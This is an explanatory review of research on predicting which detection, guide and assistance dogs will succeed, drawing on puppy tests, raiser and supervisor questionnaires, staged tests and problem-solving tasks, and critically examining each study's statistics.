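The percentages for the search test at three months are consistent with a rule that flagged 12 dogs as likely failures, seven of which failed. Twelve dogs picked at random would have included about three failures, so the puppy scores were informative, but the rule missed about 31 failures. The best result came from a different method at 12 months, which identified 36% of failures without wrongly rejecting any dog.

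Eyre and colleagues also gave their methods the scores from several ages at once, which should have allowed the predictions to reflect a dog's improvement between tests. The predictions were hardly any better, and often worse. This is only weak evidence against using improvement to predict success, because many dogs had missed some of the tests.

### Sixty puppies at Auburn

Auburn University in Alabama breeds and sells detection dogs. In 2021, Lazarowski and colleagues reported on all 60 dogs born there in eight litters between December 2018 and October 2019. Auburn's puppies start formal training at seven weeks. From six to ten months of age, they live in prisons, where inmates train them, and then they return to the university for advanced training.

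Staff tested the dogs at 3, 5 and 11 months and again after training. In the search test, a dog had to wait before fetching a thrown toy, try to reach a toy in a closed clear box, and hunt for three toys hidden in a warehouse. After training, it searched for explosive powder instead of toys. In the startle test, it was exposed to an animal-like statue, something that suddenly appeared in its path, a remote-controlled object that switched on as it approached, and a loud noise. On the street walk, a handler led it around the campus and the city centre, past traffic and strangers and over stairs, slick floors and grates. A senior trainer scored everything and then gave the dog an overall rating for detection work.

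Customers chose 23 of the dogs and Auburn kept five for breeding, so 28 (47%) counted as selected. The next table shows which scores were significantly related to selection.

| Score | 3 months | 5 months | 11 months | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild reactions to startling things | Yes | Only to the statue | Yes | Yes |
| Ease in busy places | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Combined drive score | No | No | No | No |
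| Trainer's overall rating | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The trainer's overall rating at three months was unrelated to selection, even though the trainer had more than 12 years' experience and had just watched the whole test. According to the paper's text, the rating became predictive at five months, but the summary table marks it as predictive only from 11 months. An observer who scored some of the tests from video did not agree significantly with the trainer on this rating until the dogs had finished training. The two agreed more on specific reactions, as Goddard and Beilharz had found with their trainers.

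Puppies that became more excited while searching were more likely to be selected, even though they received worse scores. The link was barely significant (p = 0.048) and may be due to chance, although one of Auburn University's problem-solving tests gave a similar result. If the link is real, a puppy's excitement may show how much it wants to work. For adult dogs, Auburn's *Foundational Dimensions of Behavior Critical to Performance* (2026) recommends moderate, well-regulated arousal, because very excitable dogs can perform worse.

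### Why drive didn't separate the dogs

Drive made no difference, even though a dog has to want to search to do the job. Of the 32 rejected dogs, 26 could detect odours well enough to go on to scent work in Auburn's own laboratory. Most dogs that fail at Auburn are too anxious in unfamiliar or busy surroundings, which matters much less in a laboratory than in a railway station.

Auburn has bred detection dogs since 2000. If a kennel breeds from its keenest searchers for several generations, nearly all its puppies will be keen enough, and the remaining differences in keenness will no longer determine which ones succeed. Similarly, height is a poor guide to which professional basketball players will do best, although very few short people become professionals.

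Dogs in both programmes differed little on some measures. Auburn had already dropped a retrieving task from its test because it didn't predict selection. This was probably because the dogs differed so little in retrieving. Retrieving was the best early predictor for South African police dogs, but their breeding centre had never selected for it. In Texas, McGarrity and colleagues left out nine of the 18 staff ratings because they hardly varied between dogs.

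Breeding can also reduce fear. Eyre and colleagues describe a gene variant linked to fear, anxiety and aggression. It makes up 18% of the copies of the gene in pet Labradors, but they found no copies of it in about 300 TSA dogs. They also report that the dogs most closely related to the programme's founders were the most likely to fail for behaviour. A successful breeding programme may therefore make its fear test less informative, because it produces fewer dogs that would fail it.

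Drive can still matter for a more demanding job. Lazarowski, Haney and colleagues (2018), in *Investigation of the Behavioral Characteristics of Dogs Purpose-Bred*, compared 146 earlier Auburn dogs. Some had been sold to screen crowds by sniffing the air behind people as they walk. These dogs had better search scores than dogs sold for ordinary explosives work, but were no steadier in busy places. Unsold dogs were less steady than either group.

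### How far to trust the early fear scores

At three months alone, the 2021 study tested whether each of 11 scores predicted selection. A strict correction for that many comparisons would require a p-value below about 0.0045, and neither the startle score (0.011) nor the street-walk score (0.007) meets that threshold. The whole pattern is still unlikely to be due to chance, because at least one measure of fear from each of these two parts of the test predicted selection at every age.

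A more serious concern is that the 60 dogs came from only eight litters, and the analysis did not adjust for family resemblance. If one or two litters were both nervous and unsuccessful, they could have produced much of the link.

Lazarowski and colleagues also don't give a cut-off score or say how many predictions were correct, so a breeder can't tell how many good puppies the test would reject. Their statistics imply a correlation of roughly 0.33 between each of the two fear scores and selection. With a correlation of that size, about 60% of the steadier half of the puppies would be selected, and about a third of the more fearful half. The gap would probably be smaller in new dogs, since the researchers had no held-out data.

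Selection depended partly on the market, since customers may accept a dog in a year when few are for sale and turn down a similar one the next year. Auburn's staff also withheld dogs they thought nobody would buy, and counted them as rejected. This could have strengthened the link between selection and the later scores in particular, because by then the scorers may already have had a view on which dogs to offer.

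### 304 Auburn dogs

A larger analysis gives less support for testing at three months. In *Behavioral components define operational suitability metric for detection dog success*, Zheng, Lazarowski and colleagues (2026) used records of 304 Auburn dogs, nearly all scored under an older version of the test. Of the 304 dogs, 190 (62.5%) succeeded. The researchers repeatedly held back a fifth of the data to check their predictions.

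Predictions based on the trainers' behaviour scores and overall rating were correct for 59% of dogs at three months and 77% at 12 months. The analysis included only the 180 dogs with complete scores. If those dogs succeeded at about the same rate as the rest, predicting that every dog would succeed would have been correct more often than using the three-month scores.

The environmental scores alone also reached only 59% at three months. This counts against the 2021 finding about fear but doesn't directly contradict it. The older test defined some of its scores differently, and Zheng and colleagues had to leave out both startle scores because too many were missing. The failures in the full group also included 24 dogs with medical problems.

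At three and six months, the most useful predictor was which litter a puppy came from. This worked because the method used data on how some of the puppy's littermates had turned out. A kennel wouldn't have those results for a new litter, because littermates finish training at about the same time, but it could look at how the parents' earlier puppies did.

The larger group also helps explain why improvement predicts success. Dogs that later succeeded and dogs that later failed had similar overall ratings at three months, and clear differences appeared only at ten months. By 12 months, the successful dogs' ratings had risen by an average of 30%, while the others' had not changed. Because the two groups started with similar ratings, a dog's improvement and its latest score contain much the same information, so a programme that already has a dog's 12-month score may gain little from knowing how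 much the dog improved.

Auburn University's *Early Prediction of Explosive Detection Canine Success* (2026) advises breeders to treat fear and low drive differently, because fearfulness in a puppy often persists, whereas weak performance often improves with maturity and experience. According to the guidance, behaviour after 12 months is the best predictor of long-term success. The evidence for waiting until then is stronger than the evidence for rejecting a fearful three-month-old. Lazarowski and colleagues thought it unlikely that a programme would drop a dog because of a single test, and they suggested using the results to decide what each puppy needs to practise.

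## Tests and ratings of adolescent dogs

A guide dog school can test dogs well after eight weeks of age and still save money, because formal training, the most expensive stage, starts at about 14 months or later. Waiting should help because dogs' scores become more consistent as they grow up, and because testers can expose an adolescent dog to the food, animals and passers-by that it will have to ignore at work. By then the dog has also spent months with a puppy raiser, so the school can ask someone who knows it. Researchers working with Guide Dogs UK have tried both a staged test and questionnaires.

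### A staged test at five and eight months

In *Test-retest reliability and predictive validity of a juvenile guide dog behavior test*, Harvey, Craigon and colleagues (2016) tested 93 of the school's dogs at about five months, eight months or both. They hired village halls, church halls and community centres near the raisers' homes for the tests. A stranger greeted each dog, repeated the sit, wait and down commands its raiser had just given, and checked its ears, legs and paws. The stranger then used a treat to coax the dog's head through a rubber ring and laid a folded tea towel on its back. Outside, the dog walked on a lead past torn-up hot dog sausages, a toy robin that shot across the path, two plastic pigeons and a person standing still.

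This test avoided anything that might frighten a dog badly, whereas most puppy tests try to startle the puppy at some point. It concentrated on distraction, obedience and handling. The test took less than 20 minutes, but one person then spent five months scoring the videos.

Of the 93 dogs, 61 qualified and the school released 22 for behaviour. Harvey and colleagues excluded the other ten from their analysis, four released for health and six kept for breeding. They built one formula for each age and counted how many dogs it classified correctly.

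| | 5 months | 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs analysed | 73 | 72 |
| Dogs that qualified | 52 (71%) | 56 (78%) |
| Dogs the formula classified correctly | 79.7% | 87.3% |
| Gain over predicting that every dog qualifies | 8.5 points | 9.5 points |

The formula for eight-month-old dogs was nearly eight percentage points more accurate than the one for five-month-olds, mostly because a larger share of the eight-month group qualified. Compared with predicting success for every dog, each formula classified only about six or seven more dogs correctly, and by that measure the later formula was hardly better than the earlier one.

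The test is more useful than its overall accuracy suggests, because a school mainly wants to know which dogs will fail. The researchers also tried flagging only dogs whose predicted chance of release was at least 60%. They report "positive predictive values" of 55% at five months and 50% at eight, and add that 92% and 80% of the dogs above the cut-off were released.

The first pair of figures appears to be the share of failures caught. The eight-month figures fit a formula that flagged ten dogs, eight of which failed. Those eight were 80% of the flagged dogs and 50% of the 16 failures. The five-month figures fit a formula that flagged 12 dogs, 11 of which failed, out of 20 failures in all (the analysis included 21, so one dog may have lacked a complete set of scores). The negative predictive values, in the sense used for the puppy tests, are therefore 92% at five months and 80% at eight months.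 Harvey and colleagues also report a "positive predictive value" of 8% for the school's eight-week test, which is the share of failures that its cut-off caught.

On these figures, the adolescent test looks far better than the puppy test. Twelve dogs picked at random at five months would have included three or four failures rather than 11. But the numbers are small, apart from any doubts about the method. With eight failures among ten flagged dogs, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%.

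### Why the formulas may do worse on new dogs

Harvey and colleagues had no held-out data, and their formulas could easily have fit chance patterns. They recorded nearly 50 measures, counting repeated trials separately, and kept any that was even loosely associated with the outcome (a p-value below 0.1). Chance alone would produce about five such measures at each age, and they found ten. They then built their formulas with only 21 failures in the data at five months and 16 at eight.

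If most of the predictors were real, many should have appeared at both ages, but only one did. It was how long a dog stayed turned towards the sausages after the handler called it. Each extra second raised the odds of release by 4% at five months and 5% at eight, so ten extra seconds raised them by about half. This predictor is believable because guide dogs that can't leave food alone are a common problem.

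Some of the other findings are harder to believe. Dogs that shook themselves after the handling tests at five months were more likely to qualify, although shaking can be a sign of anxiety. Harvey and colleagues suggest that shaking may help a dog cope. They also give conflicting accounts of dogs that greeted the stranger in a low posture with a wagging tail. They report that this greeting at eight months, taken alone, was associated with 84% lower odds of release, but later describe the dogs most likely to qualify as those that didn't greet people this way.

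Many reactions were consistent from one test to the next. Among the 69 dogs that took both, the correlation was 0.67 for jumping, 0.61 for approaching the robin and 0.50 for time spent on the sausages. Harvey and colleagues report an average of 0.41, which covers only the 25 measures with statistically significant correlations. Leaving out the weaker ones was bound to raise this average, which they compare favourably with the 0.34 they cite for young dogs from Fratkin and colleagues' meta-analysis.

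Dogs that lay down promptly on command at five months were not reliably quicker to do so at eight months, yet the formula for predicting success included the five-month result. As the researchers argue, a temporary state could in principle predict a later outcome. But a chance pattern in a small group of dogs would look the same, and only testing a new group could distinguish the two explanations.

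### What a puppy raiser can see

A staged test can miss behaviour that is rare or happens only elsewhere. If a dog lunges at other dogs on one walk in ten, a single test walk has a 10% chance of revealing this, while a raiser who takes the dog on 30 walks has about a 96% chance of seeing it at least once. The raiser also sees how the dog behaves when visitors come and when left alone, in a home much like the one where it would live as a working guide dog.

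Questionnaires completed by puppy raisers have drawbacks. A raiser may have known only a few dogs, may be fond of the one being rated, and may have caused some of the behaviour the questionnaire covers. Inter-rater reliability is also hard to measure when only one person knows the dog well.

The best-known questionnaire is the Canine Behavioral Assessment and Research Questionnaire (C-BARQ), which researchers at the University of Pennsylvania developed for pet dogs. In *Predictive validity of a method for evaluating temperament in young guide and service dogs*, Duffy and Serpell (2012) used C-BARQ scores from five guide and assistance dog organisations, whose puppy raisers had filled in the questionnaire when the dogs were six and 12 months old. The dogs that later succeeded scored better on 27 of 36 behaviours, and pulling hard on the leash was the most predictive behaviour.

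This is good evidence that raisers notice behavior relevant to whether a dog qualifies. But Harvey and colleagues point out that the scores could not separate the individual dogs that qualified from those that were dropped. Two groups can have clearly different averages even when most of their scores overlap, and with enough dogs even a small difference in averages will be statistically significant.

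According to Hilby and colleagues, Guiding Eyes for the Blind had another objection to the C-BARQ, which was that the questions linked to success did not match the school's main reasons for releasing dogs. The questionnaire also leaves out some things guide dog schools care about, such as a dog's reaction to wearing a harness. Other researchers later combined the C-BARQ with a test at the start of training.

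### Two questionnaires for the same dogs

Guide Dogs UK uses its own questionnaire for puppy raisers, with 39 questions instead of the C-BARQ's 100. Hunt, England and colleagues (2020) compared the two in *Concurrent and Predictive Criterion Validity of a Puppy Behaviour Questionnaire*. They gave raisers both sets of questions, mixed in random order, when the dogs were eight months old, and received answers for 359 dogs, 38 of them from Guiding Eyes. The comparison with training outcomes covers the 261 British dogs that had qualified (171, or 66%) or been released for behaviour (90).

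Five of the nine scales on the British questionnaire were linked to the outcome: distractibility, excitability, trainability, chasing animals, and attachment and attention seeking. Of the eight comparable C-BARQ scales, only excitability and separation-related behaviour were. The British questionnaire had an advantage because its designers had chosen the questions using earlier dogs from the same school. But these 261 dogs were not among them, so the result is a fair check that the links hold in new dogs.

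The gap between the questionnaires may be smaller than five to two suggests. Hunt and colleagues tested 17 scales, and only British distractibility and excitability would remain significant after a strict correction for that many comparisons. Most of the matching scales also agreed moderately or well, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.78. The exception was separation-related behaviour, with a correlation of −0.07, even though five of the six questions on the British scale came from the C-BARQ. It is strange that the same people's answers to nearly the same questions did not agree, so the C-BARQ's apparent success on this scale needs confirming.

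Distractibility was the strongest predictor, and the C-BARQ has no scale for it. The British scale covers pulling towards unfamiliar dogs, interest in food on the ground or on tables, and attempts to greet other dogs and passers-by. A dog one standard deviation more distractible than average (roughly, more distractible than five dogs in six) had 43% lower odds of qualifying.

The paper does not say how many individual dogs the questionnaire would classify correctly, but its odds ratio gives a rough idea.

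| Distractibility at eight months | Approximate chance of qualifying |
|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | 77% |
| Average | 66% |
| One standard deviation above average | 52% |
| Two standard deviations above average | 38% |

About half of the dogs that are clearly more distractible than most would still qualify, so a school that dropped them would lose about one guide dog for every failure it avoided. The score is more useful for deciding which dogs need help with distraction while there is still time to train them.

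Neither general anxiety on the British questionnaire nor fear on the C-BARQ was significantly linked to the outcome. This is surprising because fear has often predicted failure in other programmes. Part of the reason may be that Guide Dogs UK releases far more dogs for distraction than for low confidence. The results may also differ between kinds of work. Hunt and colleagues cite a study of 14-month-old German shepherds in which C-BARQ scores were only weakly related to success as military dogs.

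### Red, yellow and green flags

In the largest British study, *An evidence-based decision assistance model for predicting training outcome* (2017), 54 training supervisors, rather than raisers, rated 1,401 dogs. Supervisors are staff who visit each dog every month or two while it lives with its raiser. They filled in a questionnaire when each dog was five, eight and 12 months old, answering each question by marking a point on a 100-millimetre line. They based their answers on the dog's behaviour over the previous three months and could ask the raiser about anything they hadn't seen.

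The supervisors' ratings were more consistent than most staged tests of young dogs. Across the seven scales, the average correlation was 0.58 between five and eight months and 0.63 between eight and 12 months. A rating that covers three months should be less affected by one bad day than a test is. But the same supervisor usually rated the dog each time, so part of the consistency may come from the supervisor's settled opinion of the dog.

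By 12 months, all seven scales were modestly related to whether a dog qualified or was released for behaviour. Each extra millimetre on the anxiety scale at 12 months raised the odds of release by 2.7%, so a dog rated 20 millimetres more anxious than average would have roughly a 44% chance of release, compared with 32% for the whole group.

The supervisors and the raisers seem to have noticed different problems. At eight months, the supervisors' scores for anxiety were related to the outcome but those for distractibility were not, while the reverse was true of the raisers' scores in Hunt's study. A raiser who walks a dog every day may be more likely to notice that it constantly pulls towards food, and an experienced supervisor may be better at recognising fear. This is only a possible explanation, because the two questionnaires also had different questions and covered different dogs.

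The researchers wanted to predict outcomes for individual dogs, so they looked for extreme scores, beginning with 837 dogs. On each scale, they gave a red flag to scores so poor that every dog with one had been released. A yellow flag marked less extreme scores with at least a 50% chance of release, and a green flag marked scores so good that only qualified dogs had reached them. The researchers could not combine the scales into a single prediction, presumably because dogs fail for different reasons.

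The researchers then applied the cut-offs to a larger group, and the next table compares the results with those of the staged test. The table includes only dogs that qualified or were released for behaviour. The supervisors' flags come from the ratings at eight and 12 months, and a dog could receive flags of both colours.

| Method | Dogs flagged | Of these, failed | Failure rate of all the dogs | Share of failures caught |
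|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged test, 5 months | 12 | 11 (92%) | 29% | 55% |
| Staged test, 8 months | 10 | 8 (80%) | 22% | 50% |
| Supervisors' red flags | 42 | 32 (76%) | 32% | 8% |
| Supervisors' yellow flags | 140 | 72 (51%) | 32% | 19% |

The paper reports the accuracy of red flags as 83% or 84%, but its counts of 32 released dogs and ten qualified ones give 76%. It also swaps the usual definitions of positive predictive value and sensitivity (the share of cases caught), so the 8.4% it calls the positive predictive value of red flags is their sensitivity. It compares this with 87% for the staged test at eight months, but that figure is the test's overall accuracy.

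Green flags went to 69 dogs that qualified and 12 that were released for behaviour, a success rate of 85%, compared with 68% for the whole group. Red and yellow flags together identified at most 27% of the dogs that failed.

Even the 76% is probably too high for new dogs. The larger group combined the 837 dogs used to set the cut-offs with 363 new dogs that had qualified or been released for behaviour. The researchers had set the cut-offs so that no qualified dog in the original group scored in the red zone. Most of the ten false alarms therefore probably came from the new dogs, although small changes in how the researchers standardised the scores could have caused a few. If red flags caught the same share of failures among the original and new dogs, about 11 of the 32 correct flags were for new dogs. A red flag on a new dog may therefore have been right only about half the time, compared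 with 35% for dogs picked at random.

The researchers also decided to ignore red and yellow flags from the five-month ratings after seeing that these flags worked less well. They acknowledge that they did not cross-validate the system, which would have meant repeatedly building it on some of the dogs and checking it on the rest, and they recommend that the school check the cut-offs every year.

They estimate that dropping the red-flagged dogs straight away would have saved 499 weeks with puppy raisers and 258 weeks of formal training, but the school would have lost ten guide dogs. The yellow flags may be more useful in practice because they mark dogs with about an even chance of qualifying, and extra training might help them qualify.

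Scores from a staged test and a questionnaire agreed only partly in the 93 dogs assessed with both. The supervisors' distractibility ratings were more closely related to how well a dog obeyed commands in the test than to how it reacted to the food, robin and pigeons. Their anxiety ratings matched only one test measure, at one age. If each method measures something the other misses, a school could learn more by using both, but the British researchers did not report whether a combined score predicted qualification better than either score alone.

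### 15,374 checklist scorings

The study with the most evaluations of adolescent dogs was done at Guiding Eyes. Hilby and colleagues analysed 15,374 Behavior Checklist scorings of 3,969 Labradors, an average of about four per dog. The dogs came from 774 litters born between 2008 and 2020. The outcome was later checklist scores, not whether the dogs qualified.

The researchers first measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when two sets of scores agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. The next table gives the results for average scores, which mostly agreed better than lowest scores did.

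| Evaluations compared | Approximate gap | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Puppy test and any later evaluation | 2 months or more | Little or none for most traits |
| Two walks in town, at 4, 8 or 13 months | 4 to 9 months | 0.22 to 0.84 |
| Walk at 13 months and staged test at 18 months | 5 months | 0 to 0.30 for some traits |
| First and second blindfold tests, during training | 3 months | Mostly 0.46 to 0.72 |

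Evaluations done closer together generally agreed better, but the time between them can't be the whole explanation. On the resilience items, the walks at four and 13 months had a kappa of 0.72, although they were nine months apart. The walk at 13 months and the staged test at 18 months were only five months apart but agreed far less.

The setting probably matters more, because the dog takes every walk with the raiser it lives with but is handled by a stranger in the staged test. Some of the agreement between walks may therefore reflect the raiser's consistency as well as the dog's. A school can't learn from the walks alone how a dog will cope with a new owner.

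Hilby and colleagues then classed scores of 3 or higher as good and lower scores as poor. Depending on the trait, the evaluations and the method, 75% to 99.9% of dogs with a good early score also scored well later. Among dogs with a poor early score, 0% to 73% scored poorly later. The 73% was for adaptability on the two blindfold tests, using the lowest score in the group of items. The figure for emotional composure on the same two tests was 62%.

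Most warnings from earlier evaluations were weaker, but some were still useful. For the group of items that trainers call distraction, 29% to 37% of dogs whose lowest score on one walk was poor also scored poorly on the next, compared with no more than 14% of dogs with a good early score. Dogs with a poor early score were therefore at least twice as likely to score poorly later. This fits the evidence from the sausages and the British raisers that distraction is worth measuring in adolescence, although a dog that scores poorly on a later walk may still qualify.

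High agreement between tests may not help a school decide which dogs to release. Resilience had the highest kappa of all, 0.84 between the walks at eight and 13 months, yet a poor average score for resilience almost never preceded another poor one. This could happen if nearly every dog averaged 3 or higher, because the agreement would then mostly be about which dogs were good and which were very good.

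Hilby and colleagues suggest that the walk at four months might be all a school needs to judge resilience during adolescence. Their results support this more for recognising sound dogs than for picking out those that will fail.

Some low-scoring dogs would improve without training, although schools take their improvement as a sign that training works. Training may well help, but a dog with an unusually low score may just have had a bad day, and its next score will then tend to be closer to its normal level. To measure the effect of training, a school would have to compare low scorers that received extra training with similar dogs that did not.

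### Dogs that drop out of the data

Hilby and colleagues identify the release of low-scoring dogs as the biggest limitation of their study. Releases began at the puppy test, when 15% to 30% of puppies left the programme in the years studied. The analysis excluded these puppies because they had been scored only once.

Suppose a school scores 100 dogs at six months and gives 20 of them poor scores. If it kept all 100, 20 would do badly at 18 months. The test could be useful, or it could be useless and give poor scores at random.

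| | Useful test | Useless test |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs with a poor early score | 20 | 20 |
| Of these, would do badly later | 12 | 4 |
| Dogs with a good early score | 80 | 80 |
| Of these, would do well later | 72 (90%) | 64 (80%) |

If the school drops all 20 low scorers, it sees only the results of the other 80. The useless test then seems to work, because 80% of the dogs that passed it did well. The school never finds out that 16 of the 20 dogs it dropped would have done well too. It also can't compare the 80% with the base rate, because it doesn't have results for all 100 dogs.

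Dropping only some of the low scorers can make a good test look inaccurate. Suppose the school uses the useful test, gives all 20 low scorers extra attention, and then, before retesting, drops 11 of the 12 that won't improve. Only one of the nine that remain scores poorly the second time, so the test's warnings seem to have been right 11% of the time, when the true figure was 60%. Guiding Eyes releases dogs that keep scoring badly, which probably explains part of its low figures for poor early scores.

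The British supervisor study avoided part of this problem. Its researchers withheld their results from the school until every dog had finished training, so the flags could not influence any decision. Dogs released early still counted as failures. But the supervisors worked for the school and knew their own opinions of the dogs, so the ratings and the decisions were not fully independent.

Hilby and colleagues point out that keeping every unsuitable dog until the end would be too expensive. A school could instead keep a small random sample of its low scorers and see how they turn out. It could also follow the puppies it passes on to other assistance-dog organisations, many of which use the same checklist. The International Working Dog Registry already holds about 82,000 completed checklists from 109 organisations, so later scores may exist for some of these puppies.

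### Thirteen dogs in the Netherlands

A Dutch master's thesis seems to contradict the findings of consistency in adolescent dogs. In *Assistance dog candidate selection based on temperament*, Pijnenburg (2025) of Wageningen University examined videos of dogs from the assistance-dog programme Hulphond Nederland, focusing on reactivity, or how strongly a dog responds to something new and unexpected. At 13 months, 34 dogs heard a metal box full of marbles crash to the floor, watched an umbrella spring open in front of them, and met a remote-controlled car. Thirteen of them had also taken the marble test at six months.

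In a thesis, Pijnenburg grouped the dogs' reactions into five patterns, such as fearful avoidance and excited approach. None was significantly consistent between six and 13 months of age, and Pijnenburg concluded that reactivity at six months can't predict reactivity at 13 months.

The sample is too small to support that conclusion. With 13 dogs, a correlation has to reach about 0.55 to be statistically significant. Two of the five correlations were about 0.30, and the other three were close to zero. If the true correlation were 0.30, a study of this size would detect it only about one time in six. The comparison was also uneven, because each later score was an average of three tests and each earlier score came from a single test.

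Pijnenburg also cites contrary findings by Dollion and colleagues (2019), who analysed 37 years of records from the Mira Foundation, which trains service dogs. They found that reactivity was consistent between 6 and 12 months of age, and that dogs that were highly reactive at either age were more likely to be rejected.

The Dutch dogs' reactions at 13 months did little to predict which ones the programme accepted for training, a step that comes before qualifying. It accepted 27 of the 34. Of the five patterns, only keeping away from both the handler and the startling object was significantly related to rejection (p = 0.023), and that result would not be significant after correcting for five comparisons. The analysis also seems to have treated several observations of the same dog as separate dogs, which makes a link look more certain than it is. With only seven rejected dogs, the study could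 as easily have missed a useful predictor as found a false one.

Pijnenburg suspects that temperament was hard to judge from one session because the observers didn't know the dogs, and recommends adding a formal questionnaire for puppy raisers. The question about consistency would be easy to answer with more dogs. A study of about 85 dogs tested at both six and 13 months would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.30. Hulphond Nederland tests more than 120 new candidates a year, most of them at both ages.

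## Tests of grown dogs, problem-solving tasks and brain scans

Researchers have checked few of the formulas for adolescent dogs on held-out data, so it is hard to say how well these formulas would work on new dogs. Canine Companions has records on enough dogs for a fair check. It has used the same two assessments since the mid-2000s and has let researchers give its dogs reasoning tasks and scan their brains.

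### A questionnaire at one year and a test at 18 months

Canine Companions asks each puppy raiser to fill in the C-BARQ when the dog turns one. The dog returns for professional training at about 18 months, and within a week staff give it the In-For-Training test, which takes about ten minutes. A stranger examines the dog as a vet would and tries to roll it onto its side. A rubbish bag drops towards it, someone drags a heavy chain across metal, and a rag on a string jerks away from it. The dog also meets a life-sized stuffed sheepdog and a hooded figure who hunches over, bangs a cane on the ground and yells.

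In *Predictive Models of Assistance Dog Training Outcomes*, Bray, Levy and colleagues (2019) tested how well each assessment predicted success. They counted a dog as successful if its placement lasted at least a year, and they left out breeding dogs and dogs released for health reasons. They built their formulas on two-thirds of the dogs and checked them on the other third.

| | C-BARQ, 12 months | In-For-Training test, 18 months |
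|---|---|---|
| Dogs in the study | 3,569 | 5,967 |
| Released for behaviour | 60% | 58% |
| Held-out dogs classified correctly | 68% | 66% |
| AUC on held-out dogs | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Of the 10% rated least likely to succeed, failed | 92% | 85% |
| Of the 10% rated most likely to succeed, succeeded | 62% | 72% |

AUC, the area under the curve, is the chance that a formula gives a higher score to a randomly chosen dog that succeeds than to a randomly chosen dog that fails. An AUC of 0.5 means the formula ranks dogs no better than chance, and 1 means it always ranks the successful dog higher. Unlike accuracy, AUC doesn't depend on the base rate, so it is better for comparing groups of dogs with different success rates.

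Both assessments were eight percentage points more accurate than predicting that every dog would fail. They were more useful for identifying a few very unpromising dogs. If Canine Companions had dropped the lowest-scoring tenth on the C-BARQ before formal training, it would have caught about 15% of all failures, and 8% of the dogs dropped would have succeeded. Dropping the lowest fifth would have caught about 28% of failures, but 15% of the dogs dropped would have succeeded. By comparison, the British supervisors' red flags caught only 8% of failures.

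Bray and colleagues conclude that both assessments are best at identifying the dogs least likely to succeed. The percentages support this, but failure was also more common overall. About 60% of the dogs with C-BARQ scores failed. In the lowest-scoring tenth on that questionnaire, 92% failed, which is 32 percentage points above the overall failure rate. In the highest-scoring tenth, 62% succeeded, which is 22 points above the overall success rate. The gains for the In-For-Training test were about 27 and 30 points, so it was about equally informative at both ends. A school can still act more easily on a 92% chance of failure than on a 62% chance of success.

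Dogs were more likely to succeed if they scored lower on the questionnaire for barking when alarmed or excited, fear of strangers, and aggression towards other dogs. Dogs that ate droppings more often or begged persistently were also more likely to succeed, perhaps because keenness on food helps in training. On the staged test, the most useful sign was a relaxed body during the physical examination. A dog's behaviour on its second walk past the noisy chain was slightly more informative than its first reaction, which supports the testers who care more about recovery than about the startle.

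The researchers also combined the two assessments for 2,990 dogs that had both. The combination classified 64% or 67% of held-out dogs correctly, depending on the method, compared with 65% for the C-BARQ alone. It did somewhat better among the fifth of dogs rated least likely to succeed, where 86% failed, compared with 81% using the C-BARQ alone and 78% using the staged test alone. The improvement over the C-BARQ was only about ten dogs out of 200.

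These figures may still be slightly too high. The held-out dogs came from the same years and training centres as the others, and the researchers' formulas used each dog's year and region as well as its scores. Some of the accuracy may therefore come from differences in strictness between years or centres, and a school can't know in advance how strict next year will be. The researchers also used the dogs' outcomes to fill in missing scores, even for the held-out dogs, so the predictions were based partly on the outcomes themselves. This probably made little difference, because few scores were missing.

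### Reasoning tasks for assistance and detection dogs

A dog that fetches keys has to remember what it is looking for and find a way round a closed door, and testing how easily it startles reveals little about either ability. In *Enhanced Selection of Assistance and Explosive Detection Dogs Using Cognitive Measures*, MacLean and Hare (2018) therefore gave grown dogs 25 problem-solving tasks. For each job, they used one group of dogs to find promising tasks and a new group to check them. The trainers did not know the results, so the scores could not influence which dogs they released.

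The first assistance group had 164 dogs, about two years old, at Canine Companions. MacLean and Hare analysed 111 of them, leaving out hearing dogs, dogs released for health reasons and dogs that gave up on more than two tasks. The first detection group had 222 Labradors at K2 Solutions, a company in North Carolina. The next table shows how well some of the most promising tasks predicted success in new dogs.

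| Job | Behaviour linked to success in the first group | In new dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Assistance | Looking at a person when a task can't be solved | Same direction |
| Assistance | Looking at a person's face when a shared activity stops | Same direction |
| Assistance | Working out where food is by ruling out where it isn't | Same direction |
| Assistance | Finding and remembering food by smell | Reversed |
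| Detection | Following a pointing arm to hidden food | Held up |
| Detection | Remembering where food is despite a distraction | Held up |
| Detection | Finding food by smell | No link |
| Detection | Using visual clues to work out where food is | Slightly reversed |

The jobs seem to call for different abilities. An assistance dog works beside one person and needs to pay attention to that person's face. A detection dog searches off the leash at a distance, so it has to follow gestures and remember where it has been. But these explanations came after the results, and a link between finding food by smell and success as a detection dog would have been just as easy to explain.

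Predictions for individual assistance dogs were poor. MacLean and Hare chose 11 tasks and tried eight statistical methods on 121 new dogs, 77% of which graduated. The methods classified between 64% and 76% of the dogs correctly, so none did better than predicting that every dog would graduate. Their AUCs ranged from 0.52 to 0.61.

MacLean and Hare put more weight on the quarter of dogs with the highest predicted chance of success. Averaged over the eight methods, 86% of these dogs graduated, or about 26 out of 30. Thirty dogs picked at random would have included about 23 graduates on average, and 26 or more about one time in nine.

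Bray and colleagues suggest that reasoning tasks might complement the C-BARQ, because the tasks are better at identifying future successes and the questionnaire is better at identifying failures. Most of that difference may come from the base rates. In MacLean and Hare's first assistance group, 68% of the dogs graduated and 32% failed. The tasks were about equally informative at both ends of the scoring range, since 87% of the highest-scoring quarter graduated and 50% of the lowest-scoring quarter failed, which are 19 and 18 points above the rates for the whole group.

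The evidence on detection dogs is even weaker for forecasting. The first group's average age was four, and some of the dogs had already been deployed. K2 Solutions had no single pass mark, so the researchers used trainers' weekly logs, surveys and other records to compare better and worse dogs. In 90 new dogs, the average link with performance was 0.14 for memory with a distraction and 0.07 for following a pointing arm, on a scale similar to a correlation. The larger link accounts for only 2% of the differences between dogs. The researchers also treated the eight ratings behind each average as independent, although they were ratings of the same dogs, so the evidence that the two links are real is weaker than it looks.

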